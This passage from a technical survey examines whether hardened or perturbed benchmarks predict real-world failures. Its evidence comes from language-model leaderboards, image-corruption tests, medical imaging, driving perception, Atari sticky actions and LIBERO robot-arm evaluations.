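The newer scores allow a better comparison. Of the models on ARC Prize's list since July 2026, 19 have results on both benchmarks, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.74. The rankings broadly agree despite the change in structure, but mostly because the models range widely in ability. Ten of them scored above 83% on ARC-AGI-2 and nine below. Of the 90 pairs with one model from each group, 89 are in the same order on both benchmarks. Tau is only 0.58 among the ten stronger models and 0.33 among the nine weaker ones.

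A close ranking between two of the stronger models can be misleading. GPT-5.6 led Gemini 4 Argon by 92.5% to 91.3% on ARC-AGI-2 but trailed it by 7.78% to 97.46% on ARC-AGI-3. Differences in the harness could account for some of this, but even tripling GPT-5.6's ARC-AGI-3 score would bring it to only about 23%.

Paul's other example is SWE-bench Verified and its harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, where scores fell from 93.9% to 77.8% and the ranking stayed the same. R&D World's table also shows four Claude models in the same order on both tests, with Mythos 5 first, followed by Fable 5, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. But all four come from one developer, and the three with scores on Humanity's Last Exam keep their order there too, so general capability could explain the whole result.

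The rankings agree less when a model from another developer is added. Fable 5 beats GPT-5.5 by 80.0% to 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro, but GPT-5.5 leads by ten points on Senior SWE-Bench's basic solves. Both benchmarks consist of software tasks, yet an evaluator who used one to validate the other would reach a different conclusion depending on the scoring rule.

### Grading the evidence by its outcome measure

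A claim that a hardened test predicts real failures is only as strong as the outcome measure used to check it. The table lists four such measures from weakest to strongest.

| Outcome measure | What comes from the world | What the evaluator still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Another benchmark | Often nothing | The inputs, their mix and the scoring |
| Natural shifts | The inputs | Which shifts to collect, their mix and the scoring |
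| Physical trials | The physical conditions and the failures | The tasks, the setting and the number of trials |
| Records of use | The inputs, their mix and the failures | How to detect and count failures |

Agreement with another benchmark is the easiest evidence to get, and all the evidence from Paul and from Desai and colleagues is of this kind. In the weighted sum, it compares one set of artificial shares with another. The two benchmarks may agree because they measure the same ability, because they share a format, or because scores on both rise with general capability.

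Natural shifts are changes that arise in the world, such as new cameras or places. Benchmarks built from them use real inputs instead of edited ones, so the measured fₖ is more believable. But a researcher who collects photographs from ten countries still decides how many come from each, and that mix may not match any product's users.

A physical trial can expose failures that no dataset contains, such as a robot's gripper slipping on a wet cup. Laboratories usually run few trials because each one takes time and may break something. They also choose the test objects, which may differ from those the robot handles in deployment.

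Only records of use give the deployment shares pₖ directly. OpenAI used such records to compare safety tests with failure rates in ChatGPT. Epoch's office tasks, on which Hong tested six models, fall between a benchmark and records of use, because the work was real but Epoch picked the tasks and graded the results.

Deployment records are a better outcome measure than performance under a natural shift, but records for only three systems could match a hardened ranking by luck. Testing 50 systems on a natural shift can give a firm answer to a narrower question. Records also miss failures that nobody notices. And if customers send their hardest problems to the system they trust most, that system may have the highest failure rate even if it is the best at every kind of request. To compare systems fairly, an evaluator has to run them all on the same random sample of requests.

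## Image recognition under artificial corruption and natural change

Image recognition offers the most evidence on whether hardened tests predict real-world failures, because researchers have run hundreds of networks on both artificially altered photographs and naturally different ones. Two of its best-known hardened tests represent the two families of methods. ImageNet-C alters photographs, while ImageNet-A keeps photographs that a particular network got wrong.

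### How ImageNet-C corrupts photographs

To build ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, which can appear in dim light, shot noise and impulse noise.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
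- **Digital:** changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 altered versions. The score compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition:

corruption error = 100 × (sum of the network's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities)

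The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of a network's corruption errors over the 15 corruptions. If a network's error rates in fog are 30%, 35%, 40%, 50% and 60% (215 in total), and AlexNet's are 60%, 65%, 70%, 80% and 85% (360 in total), the network's corruption error for fog is 100 × 215/360, or about 60. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, has an mCE of 76.7. It makes 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean photographs but only about 23% fewer on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative version of the score, which first subtracts each network's error rate on clean photographs. By that measure, robustness barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet.

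The mCE gives all 15 corruptions the same weight, although a phone camera produces far more motion blur than frost. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adds another weighting unrelated to real-world use, because a one-point improvement counts for more on corruptions that AlexNet handled well.

### How ImageNet-A selects photographs

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet categories. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) downloaded labelled images from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and ran ten crops of each through two versions of ResNet-50. They dropped an image if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the right category more than 15% confidence. They also limited how often the same misclassification could appear, then chose clear images by hand.

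For dragonflies, the researchers began with 81,413 images. Keeping only those the networks misclassified left 8,925, and limiting how often the same confusion could recur left 1,452, from which the researchers picked 80 by hand. The manual step matters because users of these sites supplied the labels, and selecting for network errors would otherwise concentrate the mislabeled images. The researchers estimate that people classify about 90% of the final set correctly.

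Many of the photographs have misleading backgrounds. Networks associate snow with shovels, for example, and feeders with hummingbirds. DenseNet-121 shared ResNet-50's weaknesses. It was not used in the filtering, yet it scored about 2%, while ordinary networks score at least 90% on normal photographs of the same categories.

The choice of filter model still affected the results. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate networks, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) report this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, the main study of whether artificial tests predict performance on natural images.

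### Effective robustness across 204 networks

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, collected by repeating ImageNet's original process; ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes; and two sets of video frames. The artificial conditions included 38 types of image corruption, as well as adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes computed to fool a particular network.

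To remove the influence of general capability, as the partial correlation in the previous section does, the researchers defined effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy expected from the network's ordinary score

A network's effective robustness is its accuracy on a shifted test minus the accuracy expected of networks trained in the standard way that have the same ImageNet score. Suppose standard networks that score 76% on ImageNet typically score 64% on the shifted test. A network that scores 76% on ImageNet and 66% on the shifted test has an effective robustness of two points. A network that scores 80% on ImageNet and 67% on the shifted test has none if 67% is typical of standard networks that score 80%, even though its shifted score is higher than the first network's.

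The table shows how closely robustness to artificial changes correlated with effective robustness on four natural shifts.

| Natural shift | Average over image corruptions | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| Video frames (ImageNet-Vid-Robust) | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Video frames (YTBB-Robust) | 0.52 | 0.36 |

A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. The video results are considerably better. Taori and colleagues do not explain why, but the reason may be that video frames often contain motion blur and compression.

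Brightness and Gaussian blur correlated more strongly than other corruptions with shifts such as ImageNetV2, but training networks on those corruptions did not produce substantial effective robustness. An evaluator can use a corruption as a predictor even if it doesn't cause natural failures, but the prediction will stop working once developers start training on that corruption.

Effective robustness is also the wrong number for a buyer to maximise. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test of small changes between video frames. But the versions based on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the same network without that training. The training made them more stable from frame to frame than their ordinary accuracy predicted, but lowered that accuracy so much that they still made more mistakes.

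### Simulated blur and real blur

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, dispute the conclusion that artificial tests poorly predict performance on natural images. They collected 1,000 naturally blurry photographs from Flickr and compared ten networks' errors on them with errors on ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur. Nine of the networks are versions of ResNet-50.

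| Network | Error on clean photographs | Error on simulated blur | Error on real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| with more training data | 22.4% | 59% | 54.8% |
| with self-attention | 22.4% | 62% | 56.5% |
| with adversarial training | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |
| with speckle noise | 24.2% | 62% | 56.9% |
| with style transfer | 25.4% | 61% | 56.7% |
| with AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
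| with DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-152 (a larger network) | 21.7% | 58% | 54.3% |

The methods from speckle noise to DeepAugment alter the training images. Style transfer gives photographs the textures of artworks, AugMix combines simple edits at random, and DeepAugment passes images through deliberately damaged networks.

Kendall's tau between the networks' rankings on simulated and real blur is 0.84, compared with only 0.29 between their rankings on clean photographs and real blur. At least for these networks, simulated blur therefore adds a lot of information that the score on clean photographs lacks. With 1,000 photographs, each real-blur score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the order of the four networks scoring between 54.2% and 54.8% may be due to chance.

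The size of the improvement carried over to real images less well than the ranking did. Adding DeepAugment and AugMix to ResNet-50 reduced error by 20 points on simulated blur but by only seven on real blur, so the simulated result overstated the real benefit almost threefold.

The same combination helped with drawings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet categories, where it cut ResNet-50's error rate from 63.9% to 53.2%. It did little for other natural changes. In one test, networks learned to classify shopfronts from North American street photographs. ResNet-50's error rate was 27.2% on new photographs from the same region and 56.7% on photographs from France. None of the four training methods tested brought the error rate on the French photographs below 55%. Methods that alter training images also barely helped on ImageNet-A.

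The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues also found that DeepAugment with AugMix had 11.2 points of effective robustness on the renditions. Their main negative result concerns an average over many corruptions, and they say that a specific corruption might predict a specific natural shift. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) likewise finds that some selections of corruptions are much more predictive than others.

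The results so far suggest that an artificial test works best when it changes the same property as the natural shift does. Failures on simulated blur predict failures on real blur, and training on distorted textures helps models recognize drawings, whose textures differ from those of photographs. But pixel-level corruptions don't change the scene or the design of the objects in it, such as how a pharmacy looks in France rather than the United States, and no mix of them has predicted failures on unfamiliar scenes and designs.

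### Where ordinary accuracy already predicts the result

An evaluator may not need a hardened test if the ordinary score predicts performance under natural shifts. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted data. After rescaling the scores, they found that a straight line often fitted the two accuracies almost perfectly. It explained 99.6% of the variance for 219 models tested on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and 98.4% for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years.

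These models range from weak to strong, which strengthens any correlation, but a hardened test can add little when the fit is this close. The exceptions are more useful for deciding when to harden a benchmark. They include Gaussian noise on small images and Camelyon17, where models look for tumours in slides of breast cancer tissue. Models that scored 95% on slides from hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Averaging over ten training runs didn't remove the variation.

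A hospital could not have used the ordinary score to choose between those models. Hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and imaged tissue, so varying the staining would be a more sensible way to harden the benchmark than applying a general set of corruptions.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that mislabelled or otherwise noisy data, combined with irrelevant features, can make accuracy on ordinary and shifted data negatively correlated, so models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other.

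### From ImageNet to practical tasks

In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested whether networks that score higher on ImageNet also do better on practical tasks, which is closer to the choice a developer faces. They retrained 19 network designs, with ImageNet scores from 57% to 83%, on each of six such tasks. Among networks above 70% on ImageNet, a ten-point gain there was associated with gains of about 2.9 points on images of proteins in cells, 1.1 on animals in camera traps, and half a point or less on melanoma, diabetic eye disease, cassava leaf disease and satellite images.

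There was still room to improve on the eye disease task, so a performance ceiling doesn't explain the flat trend there. The winner of a public competition on the same data scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with clinicians, while the researchers' improved ResNet-50 scored 0.896. More training data and more varied images helped the network, but replacing it with the deeper ResNet-152 did not.

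This doesn't contradict Miller and colleagues, who usually tested finished models on changed images without retraining them. A model's ImageNet score can predict how well it will handle new photographs of familiar objects, even if such scores don't predict which design will learn to grade eye disease best.

Even unedited photographs reflect the choices of the people who collected them. Accuracy fell by 11–14% between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues cite a later analysis that corrected for a statistical bias in how ImageNetV2's photographs were selected and estimated a drop of 3.6%. A natural-shift dataset can therefore rank networks well but poorly estimate how often they will fail in use.

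### Corruption tests of current models

Many of the networks in these studies were trained only on ImageNet. Newer models train on images from across the web, where blur and compression are common. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) found that LAION, a large public collection of web images, contains photographs resembling ImageNet-C's corrupted images, and that modern models' scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off.

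Their replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions that rarely occur even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. The others add digital glitches, bent vertical lines, geometric shapes or a checkerboard of light and dark squares. The standard deviation of scores across nine models trained on web images was about 27 points, compared with an average of about 10 on older tests of this kind. The best of the 58 vision models in the main test matched or beat the best of 19 human participants.

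Li, Klein and colleagues want to know whether models can handle changes they have never seen, which can't be tested with familiar corruptions. A buyer needs a model that works on the photographs users send, and one that handles blur because it trained on millions of blurry photographs will still handle theirs. High scores on ImageNet-C may therefore be good news for the buyer, while a ranking based on mosaics and stickers could separate the models without predicting any failure that users would notice.

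Vision-language models, which take both images and text, show a similar pattern. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes them as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain many examples of them. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) finds them most sensitive to spatial changes and resampling, which alter an image's geometry or resolution. Apps routinely resize images, so this weakness could more obviously affect everyday use than most of LAION-C's distortions could.

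Accuracy can hide the effects of image corruption on vision-language models. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with 19 corruptions. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy because wrong answers happened to change to right ones, even as the probabilities behind the answers became less reliable. The researchers had selected questions whose answers respond to corruption, so their failure rates would overstate how often such failures occur with ordinary images.

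### Simulated and real weather in driving

Corruption tests suit driving because fog and darkness cause real failures, and images of them are hard to collect on demand. In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026), Li, Cao and colleagues added simulated weather to 7,481 road images from KITTI, a standard driving dataset. In their simulated fog, the share of light that reaches the camera from an object d metres away is exp(−0.06 × s × d), where s is the fog setting from 0 to 1. At s = 0.5, about 74% of the light reaches the camera from 10 metres away and 22% from 50 metres.

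They tested three vehicle-detection systems and required an F1 score of at least 0.65. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a system misses vehicles or makes false detections.

| Detector | F1 in clear images | F1 with half-strength fog and the lowest light | Weather settings that meet the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 of 4,201 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 of 4,201 |
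| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 of 4,201 |

In fog and darkness the order reverses completely, and YOLO11s, the best detector in clear images, is the only one to miss the requirement. An evaluator who hardened the test with only that setting would rank YOLO11s last, although it ranks first by a wide margin over all the settings. But the overall count weights every setting equally, including dense fog with heavy rain at night, so a car maker would have to reweight the settings by how common each one is on its customers' roads.

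The detectors also failed under different conditions from one another. Predictions of whether a detector would meet the requirement were wrong 34.5% of the time when based on another detector's results, compared with 0.95% when based on its own.

All of this weather is simulated, and there is little evidence that it matches real weather. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) notes that the field has no widely accepted measure of how realistic synthetic fog looks in driving scenes. *Adver-City* (2024) says simulators still can't reproduce adverse weather accurately.

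*Worsening Perception* (2021) provides a partial check by adding artificial water droplets to images from a real camera and from a simulator. Detection worsened at the same rate in both, although scores in the simulator were about eight points lower. The study then tuned the strength of the artificial droplets to match tests with real droplets on the lens. That is a sensible way to calibrate a simulation, but because the match came from tuning, it isn't evidence that the simulation would have predicted the real result.

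A better test would rank many detectors in simulated fog and again in real fog at the same places. Data for this exists on a small scale. *FogDrive* (2026) reports that the ACDC dataset has about 1,000 images of real fog with matching clear views, while the older Foggy Driving dataset has only 101 images.

Physical changes are easier to produce in a studio. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduces ImageNet-ES, a dataset of 202,000 images made from 2,000 originals by varying the actual lighting and camera settings. The digital edits developers usually apply to training images did not cover these changes. Training on the real variations improved robustness, even on conventional benchmarks.

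### Medical questions without their images

Several medical benchmarks pair a short case description with an image, and leading models score well on them. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the models needed the images. On questions from the New England Journal of Medicine, GPT-5 scored 80.9% with images and 67.6% without them. On questions from the medical journal JAMA, removing the images lowered its score by less than four points.

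The researchers then chose 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% right with the image removed, well above the 20% expected from guessing. Its score without images fell to 20% when they replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, so it had evidently been using clues in the original options.

GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on the 175 questions without images because it usually refused to answer. Refusing is the right response when the scan is missing, so this hardened test would rank the most appropriate behaviour last.

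In another test, the researchers took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that matched a different option, which made that option the correct answer. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. This test is closer to a clinical failure, because a doctor whose patient has an unusual scan needs a model that follows the image rather than the typical case. The drops are too large to be due to chance, but the new images may also have been harder to read.

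Removing images mainly shows how much of a benchmark score doesn't depend on them. It doesn't measure how often a model will misread scans in a clinic, where images are normally present. The models date from 2025, and newer generations in the study generally did better even under the stress tests.

### Simulated and real scanner changes

Medical scanners allow a more direct test of prediction because researchers can compare a simulated change of scanner with a real one. It is well established that a real change affects how models read microscope slides. *SCORPION* (2025) provides images of the same tissue from five scanners, so any difference in a model's output comes from the equipment. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) found that even large general-purpose pathology models give different results on different scanners.

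Some of these failures don't appear in the usual scores. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study in which scanning the same slides with a different scanner changed models' calibration, or how well their stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Their AUC, which measures only how well a model ranks diseased slides above healthy ones, stayed largely stable. Suppose a laboratory reviews every slide with a stated cancer risk above 50%, and a new scanner lowers all the stated risks by ten percentage points. The ranking and the AUC don't change, but the laboratory no longer reviews slides that the model would previously have rated between 50% and 60%, and it misses any cancers among them.

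In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) recommended that X-ray models routinely be tested with simple image edits of increasing strength. Glocker's group later checked how well such edits predict the effect of switching to another manufacturer's scanner. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026), Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues trained 18 pneumonia classifiers, each on chest X-rays from one of two manufacturers, and tested each on X-rays from the other. They compared the resulting change in performance with the change caused by simple edits to gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur.

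The best of these edits, changing sharpness, had a correlation of only 0.30 with the real change in performance and a Kendall's tau of 0.13. Tests with these edits underestimated the loss on Philips scans and did not predict the improvement on the other manufacturer's scans. The researchers also trained a generative model to redraw each X-ray as if it came from the other scanner while largely preserving the patient's anatomy. Results on these images had a correlation of 0.93 with the real change and a tau of 0.49.

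The 0.93 is less useful for choosing between classifiers than it looks. Of the 18 classifiers, nine got worse on the new scanner and nine improved. A method that predicted only which group each classifier was in would order 81 of the 153 pairs correctly. If it ordered the remaining pairs at random, tau would be about 0.53, slightly above the observed 0.49. The generated images therefore predicted whether a new scanner would help or hurt a classifier, but probably not which of the nine it would hurt most.

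They did better when the change was in the patients' recorded sex, with a tau of 0.70. The same arithmetic implies a tau of at least 0.36 within the groups. In mammography, the generated images predicted the direction of the performance change correctly in 96% of cases but underestimated how much performance fell on one scanner.

The generative model has to be trained on images from the new scanner, but those images don't need diagnoses. A hospital could therefore use the method before it has enough labelled cases for a direct test.

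Even the real X-rays in this comparison only approximate a hospital's actual cases. Stammel and colleagues selected them so that patients' ages and the rate of pneumonia matched the original test set, which isolates the effect of the scanner. A hospital that buys the scanner will have its own mix of patients, and its failure rate will also depend on how often doctors catch the classifier's mistakes.

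## Control tasks in noisy simulations and on real robots

Small disturbances can grow over the course of a control task, whereas an image classifier that misreads a blurred photograph gets only one answer wrong. If a robot's wheel slips, the robot ends up in a different place, which changes everything its camera records afterwards. Physical trials are slow, so researchers mostly rank control systems in simulation. To predict real-world performance, that ranking has to hold both on a real machine and under a different mix of conditions.

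### Memorised games and humanoids that stand still

The Arcade Learning Environment tests learning programs on Atari 2600 games. Almost every game in the environment's original version was deterministic, meaning that it began in the same state and the same actions always had the same result. A program could therefore score well by memorising a sequence of actions, without using the screen.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) demonstrates this with an algorithm called the Brute. It stores the sequences it has tried as a branching tree, follows the best branch so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

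Simulated locomotion had a different weakness. In the standard tasks, a policy (the program that chooses a robot's actions) moves the joints of a model animal or humanoid in the MuJoCo physics simulator. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) tried policies with no neural network, in which each motor command was a weighted sum of the simulated body's current readings. To find good weights, they changed all of them slightly in a random direction, tried that change and its opposite, and moved the weights towards whichever scored higher.

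These linear policies learned about as quickly as the leading methods, and their average score on the humanoid task was above 11,500, the highest anyone had reported. But a more complex method did much better on one running task, HalfCheetah.

A policy could score highly without walking sensibly. The humanoid earns 5 points for each time step it stays up, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000, well above the 2,500 that other researchers had used as the threshold for success. Some of the policies hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. Recht (2018), in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that the benchmarks seemed to be more about exploiting the simulator's approximations than about learning to walk.

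Adding noise to a test like this could make its ranking worse. Suppose a walking policy earns 7 points per step, or 7,000 in a full run, and a standing policy earns 5,000. If random pushes make the walker fall after 600 steps on average, it earns only 4,200, and the standing policy ranks first. Making the pushes more realistic would not help, because the fault is in the scoring rule. Mania and colleagues had a similar problem in training, where the bonus led their search to policies that stood still. They solved it by subtracting the bonus.

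### How sticky actions break a memorised sequence

To stop programs from memorising Atari games, Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions. At each time step:

1. The agent chooses an action, a.
2. With probability 1 − ς, the game carries out a. With probability ς, it repeats the action it carried out last.
3. The agent receives the next screen and chooses again. It can drop a if the situation has changed.

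With ς set to 0.25, a new action takes effect immediately three times out of four. If a memorised sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is only 0.3% (0.75²⁰). But the average delay is a third of a frame, about six milliseconds, so an agent that responds to the screen can easily adjust.

The table shows average scores without and with sticky actions for the Brute and two learning methods, Sarsa and DQN.

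| Game | The Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

The Brute led on two games without sticky actions and came last on all five with them. The learning methods never lost more than a fifth of their score and mostly kept their order, although DQN overtook Sarsa on Space Invaders. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for such experiments, likewise found that a newer method, Rainbow, still beat DQN with sticky actions, and it made sticky actions the default. Hardening is most useful when, as here, it removes one specific way of cheating and has little effect on other methods.

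Other kinds of noise favour different habits. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off. With sticky actions, an agent can probably cancel a move before it lands at the edge. With random delays, the agent can't stop the old move until the delay has passed. If the game sometimes substitutes a random action, an agent near the edge can fall whatever move it chooses, so the test favours agents that keep away from edges. That caution helps a real robot only if its motors make similar errors.

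Randomising only the start of the game is too weak because everything afterwards is still deterministic. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well.

### Which real fault each perturbation imitates

*X2Real* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robots, notes that a physical trial automatically includes sensor noise, contact between objects, control delays and hardware quirks. Simulation designers have to add each of these.

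| Change in the simulation | Real fault or condition it imitates |
|---|---|
| Late or repeated actions | Slow communication or motors |
| Random error in each movement | Slipping wheels, worn gears |
| Noise in images or joint readings | Dim light, a dirty lens, imprecise sensors |
| Different mass or friction | A full can instead of an empty one, a wet surface |
| Extra objects, new textures or lighting | A cluttered table, a new tablecloth, evening light |
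| Moved camera or different starting pose | A knocked camera mount, an interrupted task |

The perturbation also has to be the right size. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) found that a small wheeled robot's position estimate was off by about 40 cm when it relied on its wheels and motion sensors, but by only 7 cm with a laser scanner. A simulated error of 40 cm would be realistic for the first set-up but far too large for the second.

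### LIBERO and its hardened versions

LIBERO is the most widely used benchmark for current robot-arm policies. It consists of simulated household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a stove, grouped into four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Most of these policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce arm movements. Several score above 97% on LIBERO.

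Those scores are less impressive than they look. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from changes in the objects' positions too small to see. A policy can therefore do well by replaying a learned motion, much as the Brute did.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) expands the benchmark into 10,030 harder variants using seven types of perturbation: camera position, the arm's starting pose, wording of the instruction, lighting, background textures, sensor noise and object layout. The table compares five of the ten policies tested in that paper with two from 2026, ABot-M0 and ΔWAM. The results for ABot-M0 are reported in *RoboSeed* (2026), and ΔWAM is introduced in the 2026 paper of the same name.

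| Policy | Original LIBERO | All LIBERO-Plus variants | Moved camera | New starting pose | Reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.6% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 79.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 55.8% | 10.4% | 38.7% | 70.5% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 42.9% | 1.8% | 46.2% | 69.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 53.6% | 13.8% | 6.0% | 58.8% |
| π0-Fast | 85.5% | 61.6% | 65.1% | 21.6% | 61.0% |
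| ABot-M0 (2026) | 96.8% | 80.0% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 83.9% |
| ΔWAM (2026) | 98.2% | 87.8% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 91.2% |

Changes in lighting and background cause much less trouble for the better policies. ABot-M0 scored about 95% with changed lighting and 94% with changed backgrounds. The 2026 policies have also largely overcome some of the weaknesses that Fei and colleagues found. π0 succeeded in only 6% of trials from a new starting pose, while ΔWAM succeeded in 96%. Moving the camera still causes problems, but the test can swing it up to 75 degrees around the scene or double its distance, which is far more than a knock to its mount would do.

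Across the ten original policies, Kendall's tau between the LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus rankings is 0.64. π0-Fast moves the most, from eighth place to fourth. It trails UniVLA by almost 10 points on LIBERO but leads it by 19 on LIBERO-Plus.

Some of these changes depend on how many variants of each type the test includes. *DIVA* (2026) lists 1,599 variants with a moved camera, about 16% of the total. π0-Fast beats the version of OpenVLA-OFT that has no wrist camera by 61.6% to 55.8% overall, but loses by 60.9% to 64.4% when the camera variants are excluded. A factory with fixed cameras should therefore prefer that version of OpenVLA-OFT despite its lower LIBERO-Plus score, provided the other six types matter to the factory in the same proportions as in the test.

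The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) performs even more unevenly. It ranks fourth of 14 overall but succeeds in only 9.8% of trials when the camera is moved.

The severity of the changes also matters. Fei and colleagues sorted the variants into five levels of difficulty, based on how four policies performed. In *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), success falls from 90.5% at the easiest level to 56.3% at the hardest. A buyer would see about one failure in ten attempts if conditions were mostly like the easiest level, but more than four in ten if they were mostly like the hardest.

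The results for reworded instructions need a different kind of caution, because a policy that ignores its instructions will score just as well when they are reworded. Fei and colleagues therefore gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, and its success on the Object suite hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero because the policies tended to fetch the original object. Their stable scores on reworded instructions had therefore come from a serious fault.

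As with paired questions, developers can raise a hardened score by training on the altered format. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose.

LIBERO-PRO, the second hardened version, moves objects further, changes their appearance, rewords instructions, alters the surroundings, and changes the task itself by setting new goals. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and its successor π0.5, with 50 attempts per task. Scores above 90% on LIBERO fell almost to zero when they moved the objects or changed the goal. In one exception, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts on the Goal suite with objects moved, while the other two models scored zero.

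The individual failures suggest why. Policies still reached for a bottle of salad dressing after the researchers had removed it, and when the researchers put a can of soup in its place, policies grasped the can. They also made almost the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. Policies could easily fail this way in a real kitchen, where objects are rarely in exactly the same place twice.

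π0.5 scores very differently on the two hardened versions of LIBERO. It gets 84.6% on LIBERO-Plus but averages 53.4% across four of LIBERO-PRO's perturbation types, according to *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026). Neither score estimates how often the policy would fail in a home. *HABILIS Brain 0* treats its own LIBERO-PRO results only as a test of robustness to these perturbations, because the underlying tasks are still LIBERO's. Researchers have to run the same policies on the benchmarks and on real robots to find out whether the rankings carry over.

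### Tuning a simulator against a real robot

Kadian and colleagues did this for navigation. Their wheeled robot had to drive to a given point in a room without using a map. They set up obstacles in three layouts, scanned each one in 3D and loaded the scans into Habitat, the simulator used for a 2019 competition. They tested nine policies on five routes per layout, three times each, which made 405 runs on the robot and 405 in simulation. The physical runs took about 40 hours.

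With the competition's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. The simulated test was saturated, with nearly every policy succeeding almost every time, while results on the robot varied widely. A score that also rewarded short routes had a correlation of 0.60.

Part of the problem was an error in the simulated physics. The simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, whereas the real robot stops when it touches something. Some policies had learned to take shortcuts by sliding.

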